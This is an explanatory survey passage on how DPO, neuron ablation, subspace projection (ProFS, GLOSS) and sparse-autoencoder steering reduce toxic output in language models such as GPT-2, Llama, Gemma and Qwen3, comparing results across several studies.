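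DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a prompt x with preferred answer y₊ and rejected answer y₋, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β [log(p(y₊|x) / p₀(y₊|x)) − log(p(y₋|x) / p₀(y₋|x))])

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was originally and the rejected answer becomes less likely.

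Lee and colleagues built 24,576 such pairs from Wikipedia sentences. The preferred answer was GPT-2's own continuation of the sentence, and the rejected answer came from using their toxicity probe to steer GPT-2 towards toxic text. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs.

After training, every set of the model's weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, including the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons (here, those closest to the probe). Neuron 770 in layer 19 would therefore still promote the same obscenities whenever it fired. But on the challenge prompts, the average activations of the leading toxic neurons fell after training.

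A neuron's activation depends on its key vector and the residual stream. The keys had hardly changed, so the stream must have changed. Lee and colleagues compared the streams at layer 19 and found that DPO had shifted them in a consistent direction, and that fewer of them activated neuron 770 afterward. They describe this shift as an offset that lets the stream avoid the regions where toxic neurons fire.

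The offset comes from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of their value vectors moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still contribute to it because most GPT-2 neurons have slightly negative activations. If a value vector changes by −d and its activation is −0.1, the change adds 0.1d to the stream. Yang and colleagues found that only about half of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B have negative average activations, so this can't work in quite the same way in those models.

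Lee and colleagues also restored the DPO-trained model's toxicity to its original level, which confirms that the model had kept the ability to produce toxic text.

This evidence doesn't prove that DPO reduces toxicity because the toxic neurons fire less. The score of an obscenity w is e_w·x, so moving x away from e_w lowers the score whether or not any toxic neuron was active. Lee and colleagues also applied the logit lens to 295 prompts that GPT-2 had continued with the same obscenity. The word gained most of its probability in feed-forward layers, and gained far less after DPO. But each of these layers contains 4,096 neurons, so this result doesn't show how much the toxic ones contributed.

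### How much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain

Yang and colleagues tested this in 2025 on GPT-2 medium and the three newer models. Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier study, was one of the co-authors. They used a technique called activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another:

1. Train a copy of the model with DPO and record each neuron's average activation over the 1,199 challenge prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt.
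2. In the original model, fix the activations of the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity probe at their averages from the DPO model. Leave all other neurons alone.
3. Let this patched model continue the prompts, and score the results with Detoxify.
4. Divide the resulting fall in toxicity by the fall that DPO achieved.

If T is the toxicity score, the last step is

share = (T_original − T_patched) / (T_original − T_DPO)

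For GPT-2, this gives (0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.080 / 0.335, or 24%.

| Model | Original toxicity | 256 neurons patched | DPO | Share explained by the 256 | Share explained by those with a toxic word in their top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 19.7% (59 neurons) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 2.0% (7 neurons) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 0.4% (3 neurons) |
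| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 0.6% (14 neurons) |

Toxic neurons explain the most in GPT-2, the model on which Lee and colleagues based their account, and almost nothing in Llama and Gemma. In Mistral, nearly all of the 16.5% comes from neurons that point towards the probe but have no toxic word among their top ten words, so choosing neurons by their word lists would have missed this contribution.

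The share measures how much of DPO's effect the neurons explain, not how much they contribute to toxicity in general. A neuron that strongly promotes insults would explain none of DPO's effect if DPO had not changed it. However, patching also holds each neuron at a constant value, which removes any burst of activity just before an insult. In Llama, this fairly drastic intervention lowered toxicity by only 0.008, which suggests that the bursts of those 256 neurons contribute little to Llama's toxic output even before DPO.

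### Why earlier versions gave 4.9% and 31.8%

The same research group had published quite different shares for GPT-2 medium a year earlier. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO*, attributed 4.9% of the reduction to toxic neurons. A longer version, *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (2024), explains the calculation, which uses projections onto the probe W instead of toxicity scores. For each neuron i, the reduction is

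(m_i,before v_i,before − m_i,after v_i,after)·W / ‖W‖

where "before" and "after" refer to DPO. This is how much less the neuron pushes the residual stream towards toxicity after training. About 57,500 neurons, or 58% of the total, had a positive reduction. The researchers had picked 128 toxic neurons, of which only 36 had a positive average activation that DPO could dampen. Those dampened neurons accounted for 4.9% of the total reduction.

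In the same experiments, patching neurons achieved a much larger share of DPO's effect when measured by toxicity scores. Patching the 36 neurons lowered GPT-2's Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.409, 18% of the way to DPO's 0.208. Patching all 128 lowered it to 0.404, or 20% of the way. The 24% in the 2025 study comes from the same kind of calculation with 256 neurons and Detoxify, so the 2024 and 2025 results agree fairly well.

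The projection gives a smaller share partly because it measures only what each neuron writes directly, while the toxicity score also reflects the neuron's effect on later layers. Another likely reason is that the total seems to include only the neurons that moved away from toxicity. Suppose those neurons reduce toxicity by 100 units and the others add back 60, leaving a net reduction of 40. The toxic neurons' 4.9 units are then 4.9% of the gross reduction but about 12% of the net reduction.

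The 31.8% figure comes from *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, another 2024 paper from the group, which ablated the most toxic neurons and attributed that share to their deactivation. The abstract doesn't define the share. The ablations in *Beyond Toxic Neurons* correspond to only 18–22% of DPO's effect on the toxicity score, so the higher figure presumably reflects a different measure or choice of neurons.

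These ablations also tested the prediction that silencing a neuron with a negative activation can increase toxicity. Setting all 128 toxic neurons to zero lowered toxicity to 0.409, but zeroing only the 36 with positive average activations lowered it further, to 0.398. The difference is small but in the predicted direction. Even the better of the two ablations left 88% of the original toxicity.

The 36 toxic neurons account for 4.9% of the reduction but make up only 0.06% of the 57,500 neurons that moved away from toxicity. On average, each contributes about 80 times as much as a typical neuron in that group. Their combined share is small because there are so few of them.

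### Four groups of neurons

Yang and colleagues attribute the rest of DPO's effect to small changes in activation across the whole network. They sorted the neurons that had moved away from toxicity into four groups by whether each neuron's value vector points towards or away from the probe and whether its average activation was positive or negative before DPO. The table shows each group's share of these neurons.

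| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change under DPO | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the probe | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| Towards the probe | Negative | Falls (more negative) | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Away from the probe | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Away from the probe | Negative | Rises (less negative) | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |

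Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only part of the top row. The other groups include neurons that already pushed away from toxicity and now do so more strongly.

The directions in the third column are not really a discovery. DPO barely changes the value vectors, so a neuron that points towards the probe can reduce its push towards toxicity only if its activation falls, and one that points away can do so only if its activation rises. The four groups cover every possible case. What needs testing is whether the combined changes are large enough to account for DPO's effect, and Yang and colleagues did this by patching the groups one after another:

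| Neurons patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Towards the probe, positive | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Also away from the probe, negative | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Also towards the probe, negative | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| None, after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

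With all four groups patched, GPT-2 and Mistral were less toxic than after DPO, and Llama and Gemma came close. Patching can reduce toxicity more than DPO because it leaves out the 42–48% of each model's neurons that DPO moved in the wrong direction. When the researchers patched those neurons instead, toxicity rose in all four models.

These results show that many small pushes away from the probe can add up to a large fall in toxicity. They are weaker evidence that DPO works this way. Yang and colleagues found practically no correlation between how much a neuron's activation changed and how closely its value vector matched the probe (0.004 at most), and they describe the changes as largely random. But keeping only the changes that push away from toxicity should make the text less toxic, whatever caused them. A useful control would be to fine-tune a model on something unrelated to toxicity,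 then select and patch neurons in the same way. If toxicity fell just as far, the patching results would be weak evidence about how DPO works.

The effect on ordinary text is also puzzling. Patching all four groups fixes more than half of GPT-2's neurons at constant values, so they can no longer respond to the text. Perplexity nevertheless stayed at about 22, although overlap with real Wikipedia continuations fell from an F1 of 0.193 to 0.170.

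### Small edits to many activations

Patching requires a DPO-trained model to copy from. Yang and colleagues also devised an edit that needs only the original model and a probe. For a neuron with activation m and value vector v, the new activation is

m − α|m| if v points towards the probe, and m + α|m| if it points away

With α = 0.01, each activation changes by 1%. The neurons in each group were ranked by similarity to the probe, and applying this change to 55% of them gave the best balance between toxicity and F1.

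Changes of 1% can matter because they all have the same sign. Suppose each of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer pushes by one unit, at random, towards or away from toxicity. Most of the pushes cancel, and the total is typically about √14,336, or 120 units. The edits don't cancel, so changing 55% of the neurons by 0.01 units each shifts the total by 79 units, about two-thirds of its typical size.

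| Model | Toxicity: DPO | Toxicity: editing | Perplexity: DPO | Perplexity: editing | F1: DPO | F1: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.210 | 0.203 | 23 | 22 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.241 | 15 | 7.1 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 | 0.216 | 172 | 96 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.125 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

Yang and colleagues' claim that editing reduces toxicity more than DPO is clearly true in Mistral, but the two methods tie in Llama and the difference in GPT-2 is tiny. Editing keeps perplexity close to the original model's, while DPO roughly doubles it in Llama. But editing lowers F1 by 5–13% compared with the original models, while DPO changes it by less than 2%. The choice of 55% after seeing the results also gives editing a slight advantage.

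Another version needs no probe. It finds the toxic direction by averaging the embeddings of five obscenities and subtracting the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". When the researchers edited 60% of the neurons this way, toxicity was lower than after DPO in Gemma (0.216) and Mistral (0.162), but higher in GPT-2 (0.238) and Llama (0.258). Ten words are evidently enough to find a useful direction, even though the neurons with the most offensive word lists explain so little of DPO's effect.

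### Zeroing 500 neurons

In January 2026, Duan and colleagues reported a more direct test of ablation, without a comparison to DPO. They set the activations of the 500 neurons closest to a toxicity probe to zero, and the Detoxify toxicity score on the challenge prompts fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B-Base.

Amplifying toxic neurons had a much larger effect than silencing them. When Duan and colleagues multiplied the positive activations of toxic neurons in Qwen3 by 10, toxicity rose rapidly as they amplified more neurons. These neurons can therefore cause toxic text when strongly activated, but the model can also write toxic text without them. An experiment that only amplifies a neuron tends to overstate how much the model normally relies on it.

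Duan and colleagues also looked at what happens when activations change sign. The table shows three Qwen3 neurons that they classify as non-toxic and one that they classify as toxic:

| Layer | Neuron | Classified as | Words promoted by a positive activation | Words promoted by a negative activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2049 | Non-toxic | adjacent, ographic, edic | obscenities |
| 20 | 1490 | Non-toxic | setFrame, umbing, icer | obscenities, fool |
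| 22 | 2198 | Non-toxic | heed, stable, categoryName | obscenities |
| 26 | 33 | Toxic | an obscenity, albums, peaked | qed, response, assertFalse |

In another test, they reversed the sign of activations wherever necessary to make the neurons push away from the toxic direction, and Qwen3's toxicity fell almost to zero. The sign clearly has a large influence on the output, though a score near zero doesn't show that the text was still readable.

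Duan and colleagues chose the "non-toxic" neurons in the table for their low cosine similarity to the probe, the lowest of any neurons, so they are not typical harmless neurons. Their value vectors point away from the probe, so it is unsurprising that they promote obscenities when reversed. Yang and colleagues found similar neurons in all four of their models. Zeroing only the 500 neurons at the toxic end of the ranking leaves such neurons untouched.

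This should matter more in Qwen3 than in GPT-2. Negative activations in GPT-2 are always small, although many neurons with negative activations could still have a noticeable effect together.

### Building an insult from "work" and "art"

Duan and colleagues explain the small effect of ablation by arguing that the remaining neurons can reconstruct toxic content. The toy model with three words shows how. Its output vectors are (1, 0) for "work", (0.8, −0.2) for "art" and (0, 1) for "trash". Suppose we have deleted the neuron that promotes "trash", and two others remain:

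- Neuron A has the value vector (1, 0.6). Its scores are 1.00 for "work", 0.68 for "art" and 0.60 for "trash", so its top word is "work".
- Neuron B has the value vector (0.3, −0.8). Its scores are 0.30 for "work", 0.40 for "art" and −0.80 for "trash", so its top word is "art".

Neither neuron looks toxic. But if A has an activation of 1 and B has an activation of −1, together they add

(1, 0.6) − (0.3, −0.8) = (0.7, 1.4)

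to the residual stream. This raises the score of "trash" by 1.4, compared with 0.7 for "work" and 0.28 for "art". Starting from the same residual stream as before, x = (1, 0.5), the probabilities are:

| Activation of A | Activation of B | Change in the score of "trash" | work | art | trash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 58% | 34% | 8% |
| 1 | 0 | +0.6 | 51% | 28% | 21% |
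| 0 | −1 | +0.8 | 29% | 19% | 52% |
| 1 | −1 | +1.4 | 37% | 18% | 45% |

"Trash" is very unlikely when both activations are positive, but it becomes the most likely word when B's activation is negative. Most of the risk of producing "trash" therefore comes from B. Neuron A also raises the score of "trash", but it raises the score of "work" more, so activating A while B's activation is negative lowers the probability of "trash" from 52% to 45%.

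Neurons A and B can even replace the deleted neuron exactly. Its value vector was (−0.2, 1), which they can produce with activations of about 0.14 for A and −1.14 for B. In two dimensions, any two vectors that don't lie on the same line can be combined to make any other. A layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 value vectors in a space of 1,024 dimensions, so after we delete a few hundred, the rest can almost certainly still produce any direction, provided their activations can take any value.

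This shows only that the remaining neurons could rebuild a toxic vector. The same argument applies to any deleted neuron, including one that promotes units of measurement. Real activations also can't take arbitrary values, because the text and the key vectors determine them. A simpler explanation for the small effect of ablation is that the other neurons, along with attention, may have supplied most of the support for toxic words all along, which would leave little to reconstruct.

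### Whether later layers compensate

The explanations predict different effects on the rest of the network. If other components already supported the insult before the ablation, their contributions should stay about the same afterward. If the network compensates for the silenced neurons, some of those contributions should change to support the insult more.

Researchers have observed such compensation in attention layers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated single attention layers while studying how language models recall facts, and found that another layer then compensated for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for individual attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, in models of various families and sizes. On ordinary training text, the compensation was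 incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original loss.

Part of this compensation comes from the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by the spread of its entries. Suppose the spread is 10 and an insult has a score of 50 before normalisation, of which one component supplies 10. The normalised score is 50 / 10 = 5. Removing the component lowers the score before normalisation to 40, so the normalised score would be 4 if the spread stayed at 10. But the removal may also reduce the spread, say to 9. The normalised score is then 40 / 9 ≈ 4.4, which restores over 40% of the loss. A single feed-forward neuron is usually too small to change the spread much, but 500 together might.

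Some feed-forward neurons also compensate for ablations. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons whose effect they call anti-erasure. The name suggests that these neurons normally cancel part of what an attention head writes, and cancel less of it when the head is missing. McGrath and colleagues found a related effect in late feed-forward layers, which tend to push down whichever word is currently most likely. If an ablation meant that an obscenity was no longer the most likely word, these layers might stop pushing it down, which would undo some of the benefit.

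These findings concern attention, not toxic neurons, so they show only that compensation is plausible. Figures from *Beyond Toxic Neurons* suggest that it isn't very strong in GPT-2. The 36 dampened neurons accounted for 4.9% of DPO's effect based only on what each neuron writes directly, but 18% based on the toxicity of the output, which includes any response from later layers. If later layers compensated strongly, the second figure should be smaller than the first. The comparison is rough because the two percentages use different measures, and it involves far fewer neurons than the ablation of 500.

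A direct test would run the same toxic text through a model with and without the 500 neurons and record how much every other component adds to each insult's score. If each version wrote its own text instead, the sentences would soon differ and the activations would no longer be comparable.

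## Removing toxic directions instead of neurons

Silencing a few hundred toxic neurons leaves most of a model's toxicity in place, partly because thousands of other neurons weakly promote the same words. An alternative is to keep every neuron and remove the toxic direction in the residual stream that many of them share.

Let d be a vector of length 1 that points towards toxic words. The dot product v·d measures how far a value vector v points along d. Subtracting that part gives

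v_new = v − (v·d) d

If a developer does this for every neuron in a layer, the layer's output has no component along d, whatever the activations are:

d · Σ_i m_i v_i,new = Σ_i m_i (v_i·d − v_i·d) = 0

When we remove a direction, the sign of a neuron's activation doesn't matter, so the edit works for gated layers as well as older designs. The neurons also can't combine to recreate the removed direction. If we delete 500 neurons from GPT-2 medium, the other 97,804 value vectors can still span all 1,024 dimensions of the residual stream. Removing two directions from a layer keeps all its neurons but limits its output to 1,022 dimensions.

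To remove several directions d_1 … d_k at right angles to each other, one builds a matrix P that picks out the part of any vector lying in the toxic subspace they span:

P = Σ_j d_j d_jᵀ and W_new = (I − P) W

Here W is the second feed-forward matrix, whose columns are the value vectors, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged.

In the toy model with three words, neurons A and B had the value vectors (1, 0.6) and (0.3, −0.8), and together they could promote "trash" although neither has it as its top word. The output vector of "trash" is (0, 1), and removing this direction from the value vectors leaves (1, 0) and (0.3, 0). With A at an activation of 1 and B at −1, their joint output changes from (0.7, 1.4) to (0.7, 0). Their push on "trash" falls from 1.4 to 0, while their push on "work" stays at 0.7. As a small side effect, their push on the harmless word "art" rises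 from 0.28 to 0.56, because its vector, (0.8, −0.2), points slightly away from "trash".

| Activation of A | Activation of B | Probability of "trash" before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 1 | 8% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 21% | 12% |
| 0 | −1 | 52% | 31% |
| 1 | −1 | 45% | 15% |

The first row doesn't change because the starting residual stream, (1, 0.5), already supports "trash". In a real model, that support could come from attention, the token embeddings or layers that the developer didn't edit. In the second row, the insult becomes slightly more likely because B, at a positive activation, had been pushing against "trash", and the edit removes pushes against the word as well as pushes toward it.

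### ProFS

To use this edit on a real model, one has to find the toxic directions. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, do so by comparing a model's internal states on pairs of sentences. They call the method ProFS, for Projection Filter for Subspaces. It uses 500 of the pairs of toxic and harmless text that Lee and colleagues built for DPO. For each layer to be edited, it takes four steps:

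1. Run the model on both sentences of every pair and record one vector per sentence. Subtract the harmless vector from the toxic one, and stack the 500 differences as the rows of a matrix T.
2. Average the harmless vectors to get μ, and remove the direction of μ from every row of T. This step is called centring.
3. Apply singular value decomposition to T and keep the first k directions.
4. Build P from these directions and replace the second feed-forward matrix W with (I − P)W.

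The subtraction and the centring rest on a simple model of what a sentence's vector contains:

toxic sentence: x⁺ = a⁺μ + t + c + u⁺

harmless sentence: x⁻ = a⁻μ + c + u⁻

The term in μ represents very common words, t is the toxic part, c is the subject matter that the two sentences share, and u is noise. Subtracting one sentence's vector from the other's cancels c. Centring removes what remains of μ, leaving only the toxic part and some noise. Singular value decomposition then finds the directions that explain most of the differences. The larger the toxic differences are relative to the noise, the closer these directions are to the true toxic subspace.

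Uppaal and colleagues projected the results for layer 14 of GPT-2 medium onto the vocabulary:

| Vector | Top tokens |
|---|---|
| Average of the harmless sentences (μ) | commas, "and", "the", "in" |
| First direction | strong obscenities |
| Second direction | "stupid", "really", "kinda", milder swear words |
| Third direction | "disclaimer", "Opinion", "Statement" |
| Fourth direction | "nation", "globalization", "continent", "empire" |

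The third and fourth directions have nothing to do with toxicity. The two sentences of a pair evidently differ in subject as well as in tone, so the subtraction doesn't cancel c completely. For GPT-2, Uppaal and colleagues therefore removed only two directions per layer. They chose this number by making a statistical estimate and then testing different values. In models with 6 to 7 billion parameters they removed ten, and some of those may well represent topics too. They warn that such methods depend heavily on the choice of directions, and that a poor choice can badly damage a model.

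The effect of centring shows how bad the damage can be. The table gives average Detoxify scores on the challenge prompts, written as percentages:

| GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| DPO with 2,000 pairs | 36% | 29.9 |
| ProFS with 500 pairs | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| ProFS without centring | 9.9% | 94.9 |

Without centring, the first direction the decomposition finds is practically μ, so the edit removes the model's support for words such as "the" and "and". Toxicity falls to 9.9%, but the model continues "Bloody" with fragments of computer code.

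With centring, ProFS removed 44% of the toxicity and raised perplexity by 9%. Toxification Reversal, which steers attention heads during generation, did almost as well, lowering toxicity to 27.9%, but it needs two passes through the model. DExperts, which adjusts word probabilities using additional models, lowered toxicity much further, to 13.9%, but made the text less fluent. Unlike both, ProFS changes the weights once and adds no computation when the model runs.

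### Wrong labels and the link to DPO

ProFS gave almost the same result when Uppaal and colleagues swapped the labels of half the pairs, so that the program treated the toxic sentence as the harmless one. DPO, by contrast, got worse as they swapped more labels. The reason is algebraic. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of one row of T. The directions depend only on TᵀT, which is the sum of ttᵀ over all rows t, and (−t)(−t)ᵀ equals ttᵀ. (The match isn't exact in practice, because the swap also changes μ slightly.)

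The method would therefore work about as well if every label were wrong, which is useful when annotators disagree about which of two texts is worse. But the experiment doesn't cover other errors, such as pairs in which neither sentence is toxic. Such pairs would add noise to T, as other irrelevant differences do.

Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step. In a simplified one-layer model, they show that the first step of DPO also depends on the differences between toxic and harmless sentences. DPO averages these differences over many pairs, which cancels noise slowly, while singular value decomposition extracts the main directions from a few pairs. In GPT-2, a much larger share of DPO's first update lay in the toxic subspace than expected by chance, and the share grew as the number of pairs increased from 8 to 128.

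The result covers only the first of many training steps. Lee and colleagues found that a complete DPO run hardly changes the value vectors and works through an offset that builds up across layers. So the two methods may start out similarly but change the model in different ways.

### GLOSS

Duan and colleagues think ProFS has a weakness because it treats each layer separately. Some layers (discussed in the next section) express toxicity only faintly, so the difference between a toxic and a harmless sentence there is mostly noise, and ProFS removes that noise. Their own method, GLOSS, pools the evidence from all layers and removes the same subspace from every layer. They presented it in January 2026 and published it in the ACL conference proceedings in July.

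A shared subspace is plausible because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. In *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), an earlier version of the work, Duan and colleagues extracted the leading direction from each layer of GPT-2 medium and picked the five with the most obscene word lists. These came from different layers, but their cosine similarities were close to 1. Choosing vectors by their word lists favours similar vectors, but similarities this high suggest the layers write in nearly the same direction. The 2026 version also found toxic directions that were less alike, so one direction isn't enough.

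A second experiment is less convincing. Duan and colleagues took the average residual stream on harmless text in the first and last layers, added 100 times a toxic direction from a middle layer, and found that the top tokens became obscenities. But vocabulary projection is linear:

E(x + 100d) = E·x + 100 E·d

With such a large factor, the second term would probably dominate for any x, so the result is weak evidence about whether the first or last layer uses this direction.

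GLOSS extracts candidate directions from each layer's feed-forward outputs on 500 pairs, much as ProFS does. It then adds two steps before the edit.

The first is a ranking. GLOSS projects each candidate direction onto the vocabulary and computes the share of its top tokens that appear on a list of banned words:

score(d) = (number of the top m tokens on the list) / m

The method keeps only directions whose score exceeds the average by one or two standard deviations, depending on the model. This threshold would have discarded the "globalization" direction in the GPT-2 example. It would probably also discard a direction of words such as "delusional" and "coward", which are insulting but not on the list of banned words. Duan and colleagues note that a toxicity classifier could replace the list. A smaller problem is that the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the obscenities may appear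 at the bottom of a candidate's list. The published formula counts only the top, so anyone who implements it should check both ends.

The second addition merges the surviving directions, many of which are near-duplicates. GLOSS uses principal component analysis to replace them with a smaller set of perpendicular directions that explains 75–80% of their variation. Principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting the average vector, but that would discard what the near-duplicates have in common, so the program presumably skips this step or handles it differently. The perpendicular directions form P, and GLOSS replaces W with (I − P)W in a range of layers.

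### Results and costs

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B-base. The longer prompts are roughly 1,500 English ones from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a later collection in 17 languages. Toxicity is again the average Detoxify score of the first ten generated tokens.

| Method | Toxicity, challenge prompts | Toxicity, longer prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.452 | 0.614 | 10.60 |
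| DPO (2,000 pairs) | 0.392 | 0.376 | 11.28 |
| ProFS (500 pairs) | 0.317 | 0.388 | 12.47 |
| GLOSS (500 pairs) | 0.253 | 0.134 | 11.38 |
| Self-Examination | 0.243 | 0.142 | 10.62 |

On the challenge prompts, GLOSS reduced toxicity by 44%, ProFS by 30% and DPO by 13%. GLOSS raised perplexity by 7%, about as much as DPO and much less than ProFS. GLOSS had a larger advantage over ProFS on the longer prompts.

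Self-Examination did equally well without editing any weights. The model checks its own answer, tries again up to three times if the answer seems harmful, and refuses to respond if the last attempt still does. This doesn't change perplexity, but it takes extra computation for every answer and works only if whoever runs the model keeps the check in place. Some of the low toxicity score presumably comes from refusals. Gemma-2-9B was less toxic with GLOSS than with Self-Examination on both sets of prompts. Qwen3-14B-base was less toxic with GLOSS on the challenge prompts (0.214 against 0.242) but not on the longer ones (0.242 against 0.225).

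How GLOSS compares with DPO depends on how thoroughly the DPO model is trained. In Duan and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-8B, GLOSS reduced toxicity by 43% and DPO by 36%. Yang and colleagues' DPO run on the same model, scored with the same classifier, reduced it by 51%, although perplexity doubled and the continuations were longer. So GLOSS beats DPO with 2,000 pairs, but a stronger DPO run may remove more toxicity while raising perplexity more.

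GLOSS also needed several hundred pairs for most of its effect on Qwen3-8B-base. With 50 pairs, it lowered the model's toxicity only to 0.428. Uppaal and colleagues obtained a large reduction in GPT-2's toxicity using ProFS with the same number of pairs.

Perplexity understates the damage to at least one model. In Qwen3-14B-base, it rose only from 9.67 to 10.14, but the similarity between the model's writing on a subject and the Wikipedia article on it fell 22%, from 0.486 to 0.378. DPO lowered the same similarity score to 0.432, and ProFS lowered it to 0.362.

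### A random subspace and a run without ranking

Removing any part of a model's weights might make its output less toxic simply by making it worse. To test this, Duan and colleagues removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, at right angles to the toxic one. In a separate run they left out the ranking by banned words. Each cell gives toxicity on the challenge prompts, then perplexity:

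| Model | Unedited | ProFS | GLOSS | GLOSS without ranking | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base | 0.452 / 10.60 | 0.317 / 12.47 | 0.253 / 11.38 | 0.298 / 15.24 | 0.462 / 13.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 / 9.71 | 0.296 / 11.59 | 0.245 / 11.16 | 0.305 / 12.47 | 0.413 / 12.57 |
| Qwen3-14B-base | 0.469 / 9.67 | 0.227 / 10.75 | 0.214 / 10.14 | 0.248 / 10.37 | 0.473 / 10.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 / 15.76 | 0.231 / 18.76 | 0.228 / 17.37 | 0.267 / 17.65 | 0.414 / 17.57 |

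Removing a random subspace changed toxicity by at most 0.014, even though it raised perplexity more than GLOSS did in all four models. This rules out general damage as the explanation for GLOSS's effect on toxicity, and it is some of the best evidence in the field that an edit works because of what it removes. It also shows that a few directions account for much of the feed-forward layers' contribution to toxic text.

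Much of GLOSS's improvement over ProFS, perhaps all of it, seems to come from the list of banned words used for ranking, although Duan and colleagues attribute it to the global subspace. Without ranking, the global version left more toxicity than ProFS in three of the four models. Adding the same ranking to ProFS, while still editing each layer separately, would test this further. In Gemma-2-9B, the gap between the full method and ProFS is also so small (0.228 against 0.231) that it could easily be chance.

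Removing the toxic subspace leaves about half of the original toxicity. The edit doesn't directly change what attention or the layers outside the edited range write to the residual stream. A model can also generate abusive text using words that are only weakly related to the removed directions.

### Sparse autoencoder features

ProFS and GLOSS need pairs of toxic and harmless sentences to find their directions. A sparse autoencoder supplies a large catalogue of directions in advance, from which a researcher can pick the toxic ones. It is a small network that someone trains to reproduce a model's residual stream x from a list of numbers, most of which are zero:

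h = f(W_enc x + b_enc), x ≈ W_dec h + b_dec

Each entry of h is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the feature contributes. A feed-forward layer with ReLU neurons has the same form, but the features are not parts of the language model, and training rewards the autoencoder for using only a few of them at a time. Ideally, each feature then stands for one concept.

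Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, tried this on two models with public autoencoders, GPT-2 small (about 25,000 features per layer) and Gemma-2-2B (about 16,000). They ran a string of profane and insulting words through each autoencoder and noted which features responded most strongly or most often. They read automatic descriptions of these features on the website Neuronpedia and discarded the irrelevant features, which left three to eight per layer.

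They intervened in two ways. Ablation sets the feature's activation to zero. Steering subtracts the feature's direction v_f from the residual stream:

x_new = x − s a_max v_f

where a_max is the highest activation of the feature on the autoencoder's training data and s is a strength between 0.5 and 2.5. Constant steering does this at every token. Two milder versions do it only for texts in which the feature fires, or only at the tokens where it fires.

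Ablation lowered the average Detoxify score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 small and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma, less than DPO in both models. This resembles the modest effect of ablating toxic neurons, though the models and the number of components differ. (The continuations had 20 tokens, so the scores are not comparable with those of GLOSS.)

Constant steering had a much larger effect. In GPT-2 small, one feature in layer 5 brought toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 and above. In Gemma, toxicity fell to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5. Goyal and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge the fluency of 250 continuations for each setting. From a strength of 1.5 upward, nearly everything GPT-2 small wrote was incoherent, so its near-zero toxicity was not a useful result. Gemma's fluency stayed about the same under constant steering, even at the highest strength. Goyal and colleagues suggest that this may be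 because Gemma is larger or because its autoencoder has a different design, but the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

The size of the subtraction helps explain the collapse in GPT-2. In the features examined, fewer than 0.5% of activations were above zero. At a strength of 2.5, constant steering subtracts two and a half times the largest recorded amount of a feature at every token, even though the residual stream usually contains none of it. Subtracting a large multiple of one neuron's value vector overshoots in the same way. A projection can't overshoot, since it removes only as much of a direction as is present.

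Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not reveal that the model could no longer write. At the maximum strength, GPT-2 small lost about 6% on one of seven such tests and less on the others. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its knowledge and mainly has difficulty producing replacement words. Alternatively, GPT-2 small may have already scored close to chance on several of the tests, so its scores could not fall much.

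Steering only at the tokens where the feature fires preserved more fluency in GPT-2 small than steering the whole text, but it reduced toxicity by 0.05 to 0.12 less. One reason may be that some features, like some neurons, only detect insults and so fire too late to prevent the first one.

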